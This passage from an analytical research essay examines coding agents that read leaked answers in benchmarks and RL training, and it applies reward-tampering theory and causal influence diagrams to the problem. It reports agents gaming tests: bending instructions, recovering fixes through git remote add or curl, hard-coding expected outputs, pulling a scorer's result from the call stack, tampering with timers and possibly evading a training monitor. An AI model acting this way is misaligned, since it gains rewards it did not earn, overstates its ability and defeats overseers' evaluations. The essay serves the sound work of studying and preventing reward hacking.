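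Some agents followed instructions only in the narrowest sense. When told not to read a folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it, reasoning that running a file might not count as reading it. Opus 5, warned about a leak, opened a reference solution to learn its method, reasoning that the leaked answer was in a different file.

The top row needs a cautious reading. The researchers say the folder's README indicates that agents should not explore the folder, but the README only explains what the files are for. An agent that read the files under the original prompt therefore broke no stated rule. In one such run, Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it.

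The log also doesn't show whether a read was deliberate. An agent that searches every file in its working folder for a word will also open the planted files. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking, because agents may have used exploits that the log does not cover. But some of the logged reads may have been accidental, so the rates are not a lower bound on deliberate answer-reading.

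With the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as measured by how long models took to solve them legitimately. This agrees with Gui's result, which used a different measure of difficulty. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, whereas Gui's agents usually searched after getting stuck. A likely reason is that an agent can see the `admin` folder as soon as it lists its files, while Gui's agents had to think of looking for a leak. Gemini also accounts for 52 of the 113 runs with an access under this prompt, so the timing may largely reflect one model's behavior.

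### Removing the network and forbidding the search

An evaluator who suspects a leak can cut off the network or tell the agent not to look for answers. Ludwig and colleagues tried both, separately and together. The next table shows their judges' findings, as shares of runs, on SWE-bench Multilingual with the default prompt, which had no rule about lookups.

| Model | Network | Any shortcut attempted | Any shortcut successful | Public project sought | Local later history sought |
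|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 60.7% | 43.8% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Closed | 58.7% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 38.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open | 84.7% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Closed | 83.3% | 23.9% | 57.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Open | 90.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Closed | 91.0% | 34.0% | 66.1% | 38.7% |

Closing the network greatly reduced successes but hardly changed attempts. The agents kept trying to reach the public project and searched the local history more often than before. With the later commits removed, almost all the remaining successes were apparent recall from training.

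Agents searched nearly as much on DeepSWE, whose newly written tasks have no published fix. With the default prompt, the judges found attempts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs. They also judged that DeepSeek V4 Flash successfully recalled solutions in 24.0% of its runs there with the network closed, which is odd because the public projects never contained those solutions. The model may have remembered related code, or the judges may have mistaken invented code for recalled code. Either possibility is a reason for caution about the recall rates on the older benchmark.

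Forbidding lookups worked much better, reducing attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual to below 15% of runs whether or not the network was open. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rule removed about as much of the inflated score as cutting the network did. The model passed 87.7% of the tasks with an open network and the default prompt, 75.1% with the network cut, and 75.3% with the rule added and the network open.

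This rule probably did not need its threat, because the bans in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench carried none and still nearly eliminated access for four of five models.

An instruction may reduce recall less than it appears to. With the network closed, the instruction cut the share of runs in which judges found recall from 23–34% to 4–9%, yet pass rates stayed about the same or rose slightly. The recalled code may not have been helping, or the models may have kept using their memory without mentioning it, which the judges would miss.

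### How reinforcement could teach the search

Gui explains all this searching as a "learned shortcut", which models picked up in training environments that leaked the answers and still use where nothing leaks. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt the same task several times. In the simplest version, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from those with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

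Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one attempt, it passes by copying the fix from a later commit. In the other seven, it tries to solve the task without copying the fix.

| Honest attempts that pass | Average reward | Advantage of the copying attempt | Advantage of each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
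| 3 of 7 | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 of 7 | 1.000 | 0 | No failures |

If an honest attempt passes with probability *p*, the expected average reward is (1 + 7*p*)/8. The copying attempt's expected advantage is 1 minus that average, or 0.875 × (1 − *p*). This advantage shrinks as *p* rises, from nearly 0.875 when honest attempts almost always fail to zero when they always succeed.

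The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the command that listed the later commits. On the hardest tasks, only the copying attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes everything the model did in it more likely. A model trained this way could learn to search for leaked answers when it sees signs of difficulty, such as repeated failures. That would fit the pattern that Gui and Roth and colleagues found.

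The way developers select training tasks can add to the effect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes a filter that takes groups of 16 attempts and removes any group in which all attempts pass or all fail, since the model learns nothing from them. The filter would normally remove a task that no honest attempt solves. But if one attempt passes by copying a leaked fix, the group has mixed results and stays in, so the filter can keep hard tasks that reward copying.

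Training could reinforce copying even if it is rare at the start. If a model copied a fix in 1% of its attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one copied fix. MiMo-V2.6 trained on 1,568 tasks per step, so that would be about 230 groups per step. Xiaomi also grades the quality of passing attempts, so its advantages would differ from those in the table.

Later training on clean tasks might do little to remove the habit of looking for leaked answers. An agent that searches the history, finds nothing and then solves the task earns the same reward as one that never searched. Unless the training penalises wasted steps, it does little to discourage the agent from searching.

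None of this proves that training caused the behaviour. An agent that had never encountered a leak might also search more on hard tasks, because it would finish the easy ones before it had a reason to look further.

### Leaks in training environments

The hypothesis requires that training environments leaked answers, and several developers report that theirs did. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents with GRPO, reports that agents obtained the reference code during training by finding the original fix in the git history, downloading source code from GitHub and fetching packages with pip. Zhang and colleagues saw similar copying in MACO-RL's training runs.

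Gui also cites a 2026 post by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer...". If Xiaomi trained its MiMo models on those tasks, the title would be strong evidence that they were exposed to leaked answers. But exposure teaches a model to copy only if copying earns a reward, and Xiaomi describes a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking" in its training. On Gui's ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiMo-V2.6 Flash searched on four, while each of the two MiniMax models searched on nine. The share of a developer's tasks that leak answers is therefore not enough to predict how much its model will search.

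Two reports from the Qwen Team show the behaviour changing during training. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team first removed remotes, branches and tags from its repositories. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents found new ways to get the fix, either by reconnecting repositories to GitHub with `git remote add` or by downloading the history with `git clone` or `curl`. The team had left the network open because it considered access necessary for installing packages and reading documentation.

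The team says that agents learned these methods as their capability increased. But capability and training advanced together, so the model may have learned that retrieving answers is rewarded, or it may just have become good enough at using git to retrieve them.

*The Verification Horizon* comes closer to a controlled test. The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original pull request. It then tested both versions on three SWE-bench benchmarks, and the figures are averages across them.

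| Outcome, as a share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored behaviour, pass or fail | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Pass with monitored behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass without monitored behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (sum of the two rows above) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

During the unmonitored training, the overall pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Passes without shortcuts fell sharply near the end. The rewards thus affected how often this model took shortcuts, and general search skill alone would not explain that effect.

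The experiment has two weaknesses. The monitor also checked for other kinds of reward hacking, such as tampering with tests, so the figures don't measure answer-reading alone. The team also used the same monitor to train the model and to count its shortcuts. If the model learned to evade the monitor, it would appear honest, and its copied passes would be counted in the third row. The drop in total passes suggests that the model gave up at least some shortcuts that had worked, but it could still have hidden others from the monitor.

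### From one environment to another

Gui's models searched in environments that leaked nothing, so if training taught them to search, the habit must have carried over from other tasks. Training experiments show that reward hacking in general can carry over to new tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on coding environments with exploitable flaws. Both models learned to exploit the flaws, and they also did this in held-out environments with a different structure.

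EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the ability to find an exploit from the tendency to use one. EleutherAI fine-tuned two smaller models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, a difference that ability cannot account for.

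In a larger experiment of this kind in August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved no worse than the regular Opus on tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading, but a prompt saying its work would be graded could lead it to misbehave. A habit learned on graded tasks may therefore depend on the model's belief that it is being graded.

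These experiments concern reward hacking broadly, while an earlier Anthropic study taught models hacks that interfere with grading. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to hack coding tasks became misaligned more widely. In one hack, the submitted code calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the test program early and makes the tests appear to have passed. The study did not train models to read leaked answers, so it cannot show whether that habit leads to wider misalignment.

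There is some evidence that a model's willingness to exploit tests is a poor guide to how often it will read leaked answers. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by writing code to suit the tests. All four did this on at least 78% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 did it least often, although it had opened the planted answers most often of the four.

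### Whether search skill would be enough

The main alternative to Gui's hypothesis is that a capable agent needs no special training to search for a leak. Its training data covers git and may also cover how people build benchmarks. If it recognises a task as a benchmark, it can infer that a fix exists and where the builder might have accidentally left it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned this way in the bonding task, and GLM-5.3 Flash searched for an FFmpeg fix because it recalled that one existed.

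MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such reasoning could come from general resourcefulness, with no leaked answers in training. General resourcefulness could also explain the strong effect of prompts, since an agent that sees lookups as ordinary work would stop once it learns that they are forbidden. But an instruction might stop a trained habit just as easily, so the effect of prompts doesn't show whether training teaches agents to look for leaked answers.

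Skill alone doesn't easily explain why capable models differ so much. On Gui's FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code searched only on the build task where Gui considers package queries reasonable, while the MiniMax models searched on nearly all of them. Independent tests by the startup Gray Swan found even larger gaps in reward hacking generally, with rates over 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Astra is hardly less able to search than Flash. How developers train their models probably explains much of the gap, but the cause could as easily be training against reward hacking as training on leaky tasks.

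The two explanations are also compatible, because a model needs some skill with git to copy a fix for the first time, and a reward can make copying more frequent only after that. The Qwen experiment is good evidence that rewards had this effect on one model. It is plausible that they also had it on the models Gui tested, but nobody has compared versions of those models trained with and without leaks.

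## Is reading the answer a form of reward tampering?

An agent that copies a leaked fix in training earns a reward it should not get, even though nobody has altered the grader. A similar failure in agent theory is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Researchers have worked out when an agent gains by tampering and which designs remove the gain. Whether their results apply to answer leaks depends partly on whether reading an answer counts as tampering.

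*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering mathematically but does not discuss coding agents that read answers. The coding examples and verdicts below are an analysis based on its definitions, not the paper's conclusions.

### Intended and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state of the world depends on the current state and that action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers. In their running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

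They write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ (theta) is the set of parameters that determine which reward function applies. The intended parameters would reward the task the designer has in mind. The implemented parameters are the ones in force, and they produce the reward the agent receives, called the observed reward.

In the grid, the parameters are two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The designer intends +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, so two diamonds and one rock should earn 2 − 1 = 1. If the rock weight is mistakenly implemented as +1, the agent receives 3.

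In the calendar task, the state includes the file the agent submits, and the parameters include the two dates in the test and the expected number, 2. The observed reward is 1 if the function returns 2 for those dates, but the intended reward is 1 only if the function counts correctly for all dates. The two rewards differ before the agent has done anything, because the test checks only one pair of dates.

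### Two kinds of tampering

A designer relies on certain conditions to make the implemented reward function match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically, these are that the agent doesn't modify the function's source code or interfere with the feedback used to train the function. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent commits reward function tampering if it influences the implemented reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

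In their second version of the grid, the weights start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the weights. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip the weights between −1 and +1. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the weight squares. An agent that maximises its observed reward will set both weights to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. Walking around the user would also be tampering, even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because it prevents the user from correcting them.

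Everitt and colleagues say that a standard decision process alone is not enough to identify reward function tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and what conditions the designer relies on. For example, nothing in the layout of the grid makes it wrong to walk around the user. Likewise, in coding tasks, editing a test file is tampering if the grader uses that file, but ordinary work if the task is to repair the project's tests.

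A designer cannot turn reading the answer into reward tampering by adding a condition that forbids it, because the definition also requires the agent to influence the reward function. An agent that reads the number 2 in a forgotten file breaks the designer's rule but does not change the grader.

A reward function often has no direct access to the state and relies on an observation, such as a camera image. Input tampering occurs when the agent changes how this observation relates to the task-relevant features of the state, beyond the range of variation that the designer intends. Turning a shared camera changes the relationship in a permissible way. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples of tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent sticks small pictures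 of diamonds to its camera lens.

The camera with the pictures on it still works in the sense that it shows whatever is in front of it, so the definition refers to task-relevant features and not to the whole state. Everitt and colleagues describe the relationship between such a feature and the observation, loosely by their own account, as the effect that changing the feature would have on the observation. This suggests a practical check, which is to remove a real diamond and see whether the reward function's image shows one fewer, as it would unless a picture covered the spot.

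Everitt and colleagues do not count merely gaming a reward function as reward tampering. If a reward function mistakenly gives a high reward to some states, an agent can collect it by going to those states, without influencing the reward process. But the boundary is not sharp, because they also describe input tampering, in which the agent fools the reward function through its input, as a kind of gaming.

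### When an agent gains by tampering

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it leads to reward. Everitt and colleagues use a two-part test for whether causing some event is an instrumental goal:

1. The agent is able to cause the event.
2. The event in turn increases the agent's observed reward.

Changing the expected number in the calendar test meets both parts if the agent can write to the file, but fails the first part if the grader runs on a machine the agent cannot reach. Reading the forgotten file can meet both parts wherever the grader runs, because the agent can open the file and is then more likely to pass.

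The test therefore does not separate reading from tampering. It also does not predict whether a given model will take the opportunity it describes. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, every model had the same access to the planted answers, but some opened them about twice as often as others.

### Rewriting and reading as diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows how reading and rewriting lead to the reward in different ways. The diagram is a graph with three kinds of node: decision nodes for the agent's actions, utility nodes for its rewards, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at the arrow's start may affect the one at its end. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it decides.

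When an agent can rewrite the grader, its action changes the reward parameters, and the parameters change the reward:

```
A1 (edit the grader) --> Θ (grader's parameters) --> R (reward)
A2 (write the code)  --> S (submitted code)      --> R
```

When the agent can only read, no arrow leads into the parameters. Its first action affects what a command prints, and the dotted arrow is the information link that carries the output to its next action:

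```
A1 (open the file)        --> O (what the command prints)
Θ (grader's parameters)   --> O
O ..> A2 (write the code) --> S (submitted code) --> R (reward)
Θ                         --> R
```

Everitt and colleagues rely on two facts about these graphs. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the only instrumental goal for influencing it is to make it more informative about something else.

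In the reading diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions to the grader's parameters, so the agent cannot have an instrumental goal to change them. The command's output lies on a path to the reward, but that path goes through the agent's decision about what code to write. The agent's only reason to influence the output is therefore to learn about the parameters. Everitt and colleagues include a small diagram with the same structure, in which an agent influences an observation only to make it more informative about a variable it cannot change.

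A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one variable may depend on another. Working out how much the agent would gain also requires numbers. If the forgotten file is empty, for example, the output does not depend on the parameters despite the arrow between them, and the agent gains nothing by opening the file.

### What reading and rewriting are worth

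Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the days from 28 February 2024 to 1 March 2024, and the task description does not say whether to include the first and last days. Including both gives 3, including one gives 2, and including neither gives 1. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to the grader's answer being 2, and 0.3 each to it being 3 or 1. Its reward is 1 if its function returns the grader's answer and 0 otherwise.

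Without a leak, the agent's best choice is to return 2, which earns 0.4 on average. If it can read the expected number, it returns that number and always earns 1.0. If it can rewrite the grader, it changes the expected number to 2, returns 2, and also earns 1.0, so it gains 0.6 either way.

| Set-up | Best plan | Expected reward | Gain over honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader open, answer readable | Read or rewrite | 1.0 | 0.6 |
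| Grader open, answer hidden | Rewrite | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Grader locked, answer readable | Read | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Grader locked, answer hidden | Work honestly | 0.4 | 0 |

Locking the grader only stops an agent from raising its score by rewriting the grader. An agent that can also read the answer can still pass just as often, so an evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would see no effect from the lock.

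The two gains are equal here because there is a passing submission for every number the grader might expect. That is not always so. If *a* is what the agent submits and E is the average over what the grader might hold, the best expected rewards are:

| Route | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | max over *a* of E[R(*a*; Θ)] |
| Reading | E[max over *a* of R(*a*; Θ)] |
| Rewriting | max over *a* and Θ of R(*a*; Θ) |

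Each value is at least as large as the one above it. Suppose the tests contradict each other in a quarter of cases, so no code can pass them, and honest work still earns a reward of 0.4. Reading the answer then earns 0.75, and rewriting the grader earns 1.0. An agent that can do both would do better by rewriting, and locking the grader would lower its reward by 0.25.

The same arithmetic helps explain why an agent might search where there is no leak. Suppose the agent estimates a one in ten chance that the expected number is on the disk. Looking for it is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on average. If searching has no downside, that is reason enough to try, so the agent may search even after an evaluator has removed every leak from the container. This could be one reason Gui's models searched.

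### The value of information and the value of control

Decision theorists call the gain from reading a value of information. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) compare the best expected utility an agent can achieve when it observes a variable before deciding with the best it can achieve when it doesn't. If observing the variable makes the expected utility strictly higher, the agent has an incentive to observe it. The gain from rewriting is a value of control. To measure it, they compare the best expected utility when the agent can also choose how a variable behaves with the best when it can't. In the day-count example, both values are 0.6.

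*Agent Incentives* (2021), a later paper in the same line of work, gives rules for telling from a diagram whether either value can be positive. It also defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. This requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the utility.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference between valuing control and having it with a Mr Jones, who has to decide whether to water his lawn. A weather forecast helps him decide, so it has value of information. He would also benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it, so he has no instrumental control incentive. Similarly, an agent with a locked grader would benefit from changing the grader's parameters but cannot, and a leaked answer helps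 it as a perfect forecast would help Mr Jones.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why researchers needed the separate concept of an instrumental control incentive. Under the earlier definition, a chess-playing program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so, which overstated what shapes the program's moves. In the coding example, locking the grader removes the instrumental control incentive but leaves the value of control at 0.6. If the agent later finds a way around the lock, it can gain as much as before.

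Everitt, Ortega and colleagues also distinguish between two reasons to influence a variable. Their example is a system that uses a fitness tracker's step count to recommend how many calories a user should eat. Making the user more active would improve the user's fitness directly, whereas updating the tracker's software would only give the system a more accurate step count. They call the first an incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information. An agent that rewrites the grader is exercising direct control, while one that opens a forgotten file is seeking information.

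An agent can reveal the answer and tamper with the reward function in one action. For example, it might edit a test file to print the expected number and skip a difficult check. If the edit only prints the number, the agent has broken a rule against editing the grader, but the reward function still gives each submission the same reward as before.

A leak also has no value to an agent that already has the answer. Knowing whether his newspaper arrived doesn't help Mr Jones, because it adds nothing to what he can learn about the weather from the forecast. Likewise, a second copy of the gold patch doesn't help an agent that has read the first, and neither copy helps a model that was certain to solve the task.

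One difficulty in applying this theory to coding agents is that its definitions assume an agent makes the best possible use of what it knows. In the day-count example, the description leaves out information that no agent could work out by reasoning. For many bugs, though, a perfect reasoner could work out a fix from the code and the report, and would gain nothing from seeing the gold patch. An actual model gains because it cannot always work out the fix. We can still use the framework by treating the correct patch as something the model is uncertain about, but the gain then includes reasoning the model was spared as well as facts it lacked.

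The simplest diagram rules also cover only a single decision, while an agent that opens a file and then writes code makes two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds, holding all decisions but one fixed or treating the whole plan as a single decision. The second works when there is only one agent, but it no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to. In an example as small as the day count, calculating the rewards directly avoids the problem.

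### A patch copied from the history

If the agent copies the maintainers' leap-year fix from a later commit, the grader's parameters do not change, so the copying is not reward function tampering. It is not input tampering either, because the test result still depends on the task-relevant feature, which is whether the function handles leap years. Deleting the leap-year line from the copied patch makes the test fail, and restoring it makes the test pass, just as if the agent had written the patch itself.

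*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under that definition, copying the fix is not even reward hacking if the true reward is a library that works, because the copied fix does well on both the proxy and the true reward. Copying still counts as reward hacking under the broader meaning that Gui uses.

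### A hidden test that the agent hard-codes

The check gives a different result for the calendar agent that hard-coded the number it found in a forgotten file. The test still passes whether someone repairs the leap-year code or breaks it further, so passing no longer indicates that the bug is fixed.

Hard-coding the answer is clearly reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which calls a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose honest work fixes the bug 40% of the time and passes the test only when it does. Hard-coding raises the expected test score from 0.4 to 1.0 but lowers the chance of a working library from 0.4 to 0, so the calendar test is hackable.

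It is harder to decide whether hard-coding is also tampering. Arguably it is only gaming, because the test correctly reported the function's results on two dates. It never covered other dates, so the agent exploited a gap that was there from the start. On the other hand, the extra line resembles a picture stuck to a camera lens. The camera also correctly shows what is in front of it, but the picture hides that there is no diamond, much as the line hides that the leap-year code is still broken.

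Whether hard-coding counts as reward tampering depends on the range of variation the designer intends. A designer who asks for a general fix rules out code written for one test, so hard-coding is then input tampering. If the designer asks only for code that passes the test, hard-coding is better described as gaming.

Either way, the link breaks only when the agent submits code written for the test, so opening the file is not tampering. The leak makes hard-coding the number easier, but the agent could have done it without a leak, by guessing from the bug report which dates the test would use. It could also have read the test and then written a general fix, which would have kept the link intact.

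### A result fetched while the test runs

o3's running-totals routine, which took the scorer's result from the call stack, also passes without doing the job. It breaks the link more thoroughly than hard-coding does. A hard-coded number fails as soon as the evaluator changes the dates, whereas code that fetches the expected result passes on any input for which it can find one. It would pass even if the reference implementation were wrong, because the grader would be comparing its own result with itself.

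This can reasonably be called input tampering, because the values the grader receives should come from the agent's calculation, but o3 took them from the grader instead. The self-driving car is a close parallel, because its reported position no longer depends on where the car is.

The timing supports this view. An agent that opens a file learns the answer before it writes its code, so the diagram has an information link from the answer to the agent's decision. The result that o3's code fetched did not exist until the scorer ran, after o3 had submitted the code, so there could be no such link. Instead, the submitted code created a causal route from the grader's expected result to the code's output, and from there to the reward. In the diagram's terms, this is control over the reward function's input, even though it looks like reading.

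The check for input tampering gives the same result even if we treat the submitted code as part of the agent, still making decisions while it runs. Fetching the result would then be an observation, like reading a file, but whether the test passes would still not depend on whether the code can compute running totals. This also seems a strained way to describe a fixed helper function.

A more serious objection to calling o3's lookup reward tampering is that it changed neither the expected result nor the comparison, and the designer left the result where any function could find it. The definition depends on what the designer intended, which designers rarely write down, so whether the lookup qualifies is arguable. The same routine also interfered with the timer, which is a clearer case because the recorded time stopped depending on how long the work took.

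### If the reward should track ability

All these verdicts assume that the grader is meant to detect working code. An evaluator can reasonably reject this assumption, since a benchmark score is supposed to show what the model can do. So can a developer training the model, who doesn't need another fix for an old bug and wants the model to get better at fixing new ones. If the grader is meant to detect ability, a copied answer always corrupts the evidence, even when the patch is perfect.

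Copying the fix makes a pass weaker evidence of a model's ability. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a strong one, which solves 80% of such tasks honestly, or a weak one, which solves 40%. After one honest pass, the probability that it is the strong model is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If both models would copy the fix and always pass, a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

The check for input tampering also supports this argument. A less capable model passes less often by honest work but just as often by copying. An agent that copies has changed how the observation relates to the feature the evaluator cares about, which is close to the definition of input tampering.

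One reply is that the task-relevant features in Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering are facts about the world, such as where the diamonds are. An agent that found a map of the diamonds would earn more reward without becoming more skilful, and it would be odd to call this tampering. The reply is not decisive, because Everitt and colleagues allow the state to cover the entire universe, which would include the agent's own abilities.

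A better reply is that the grader could never measure ability directly. If the intended reward is 1 only for a fix that the agent worked out itself, a test suite that checks only the final code will reward some submissions by mistake. The implemented reward therefore differs from the intended one before the run begins. An agent that copies the fix exploits this difference, which is reward gaming, and Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering.

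| What the agent does | If the grader should detect working code | If the grader should measure ability |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the expected result | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Submits code that fetches the expected result | Arguably input tampering | Arguably input tampering |
| Hard-codes an answer from a hidden test | Gaming, or input tampering if the designer required a general fix | Gaming or input tampering |
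| Copies the fix from the history | Not tampering | Gaming, or input tampering on the broadest reading |

The argument from ability is right that evaluators should not count a copied pass as a sign of skill. It is less convincing as a reason to call all copying tampering, because documentation, a detailed bug report and code remembered from training also let a less able model pass more often. The designer would have to say which of these fall within the intended range, and researchers already disagree about whether remembered code does.

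Keeping the terms apart also matters in practice, because calling a copied patch tampering suggests that better protection of the reward process would prevent it. In the day-count example, perfectly protecting the grader leaves the whole gain of 0.6 in place, because the gain comes from information the agent has when it writes the code.

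## Would an agent designed not to tamper still read the answers?

A designer can try to build an agent that has no reason to tamper with the grader, instead of locking the grader. Everitt and colleagues analyse several such designs. Under most of them, the agent has as much to gain from a leaked answer as before. The analysis covers tampering in general, so applying it to coding tasks is an inference from the definitions.

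### Judging plans by the current reward function

In current-reward-function optimization, the agent predicts where each possible plan would lead and scores the outcome with the reward function it has now. When choosing at step *k*, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over the later steps *t*, where Θ_t is the reward function in force at step *t*. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. Changing a later reward function cannot raise this sum, because the agent does not use that function to score the plan.

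The reward function may still change during a run, for instance when a user corrects it, and the agent may then undo its own work. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of handling such changes.

One kind of agent plans for changes to its reward function. It foresees that it will later pursue whatever reward function it then has, so it tries to keep the present one. In the grid where the weights start out wrong, this agent avoids the user who would correct them, stays off the weight squares and collects rocks. The other kind of agent ignores future changes and plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the weights itself, so the user corrects them and the agent collects diamonds, as intended.

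The diagrams yield a claim about each agent. The one that plans for changes can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. The one that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence the function at all. The claims rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, so knowing it does not help to predict how the world will respond to an action.
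- It is state-based, so the reward for a future moment depends on the state at that moment and not on which reward function is in force by then.

The agent that plans for changes needs all three assumptions, while the agent that ignores them can do without the second.

In the day-count example, the agent's best guess of 2 had a 40% chance of being right. The example shows how the design affects rewriting and reading.

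| Plan | Expected reward for an ordinary agent | Expected reward by the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Return 2 without looking | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change the expected number to 2, then return 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Read the expected number, then return it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rewriting the test no longer gives the agent any advantage, because the original test would accept a 2 only 40% of the time. The agent still gains 0.6 by reading the file, because the current reward function uses the number in it.

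The table assumes that the agent doesn't know the expected number. But in Everitt and colleagues' algorithms, the planner receives the current reward function as an input, and they describe the function as "arbitrarily queryable". Such an agent doesn't need to open a file. It can try 1, 2 and 3 in simulation, see that only 2 earns a reward, and return 2. It could test candidate patches for a bug the same way, and it would rate a line that hard-codes the expected output as highly as a real repair. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar on a METR task when it submitted code partway through to learn about the hidden tests.

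A leak can restore a reason to tamper. Suppose the agent can't open the test file but can add a line to it that prints the expected number. A current-reward-function agent gains nothing by changing the number, but it gains 0.6 by making the grader print it. The claims don't cover this case because a grader that prints to the agent's screen affects the world directly, so it isn't private.

### Learning what the designer wants

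In another approach, direct learning, the agent pursues the intended reward function. It cannot observe this function, so it treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for that evidence is to make it more informative about what the user wants. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible.

A direct learner working on the calendar library would want the library to count days correctly. The design therefore gives it no reason to hard-code the number 2, since that leaves the bug in place. But it does give the agent a good reason to open the forgotten test file, because the test is evidence of what the maintainers meant by the number of days between two dates. Everitt and colleagues accept that information-seeking goals like this can cause trouble, and give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates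 its user about the user's preferences.

If the designer intended the agent to fix the bug unaided, a direct learner that understood this would not read the file. However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to that reward. The designer has to specify that relationship in advance, including the fact that a passing test is weak evidence of skill if the agent looked up the answer.

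A counterfactual reward function avoids some of this work. The agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the actual reward function, except information about the counterfactual one. But a locked grader is the same under every policy, so the counterfactual grader is the actual one, and a leaked answer is just as useful to this agent as to an ordinary one.

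### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

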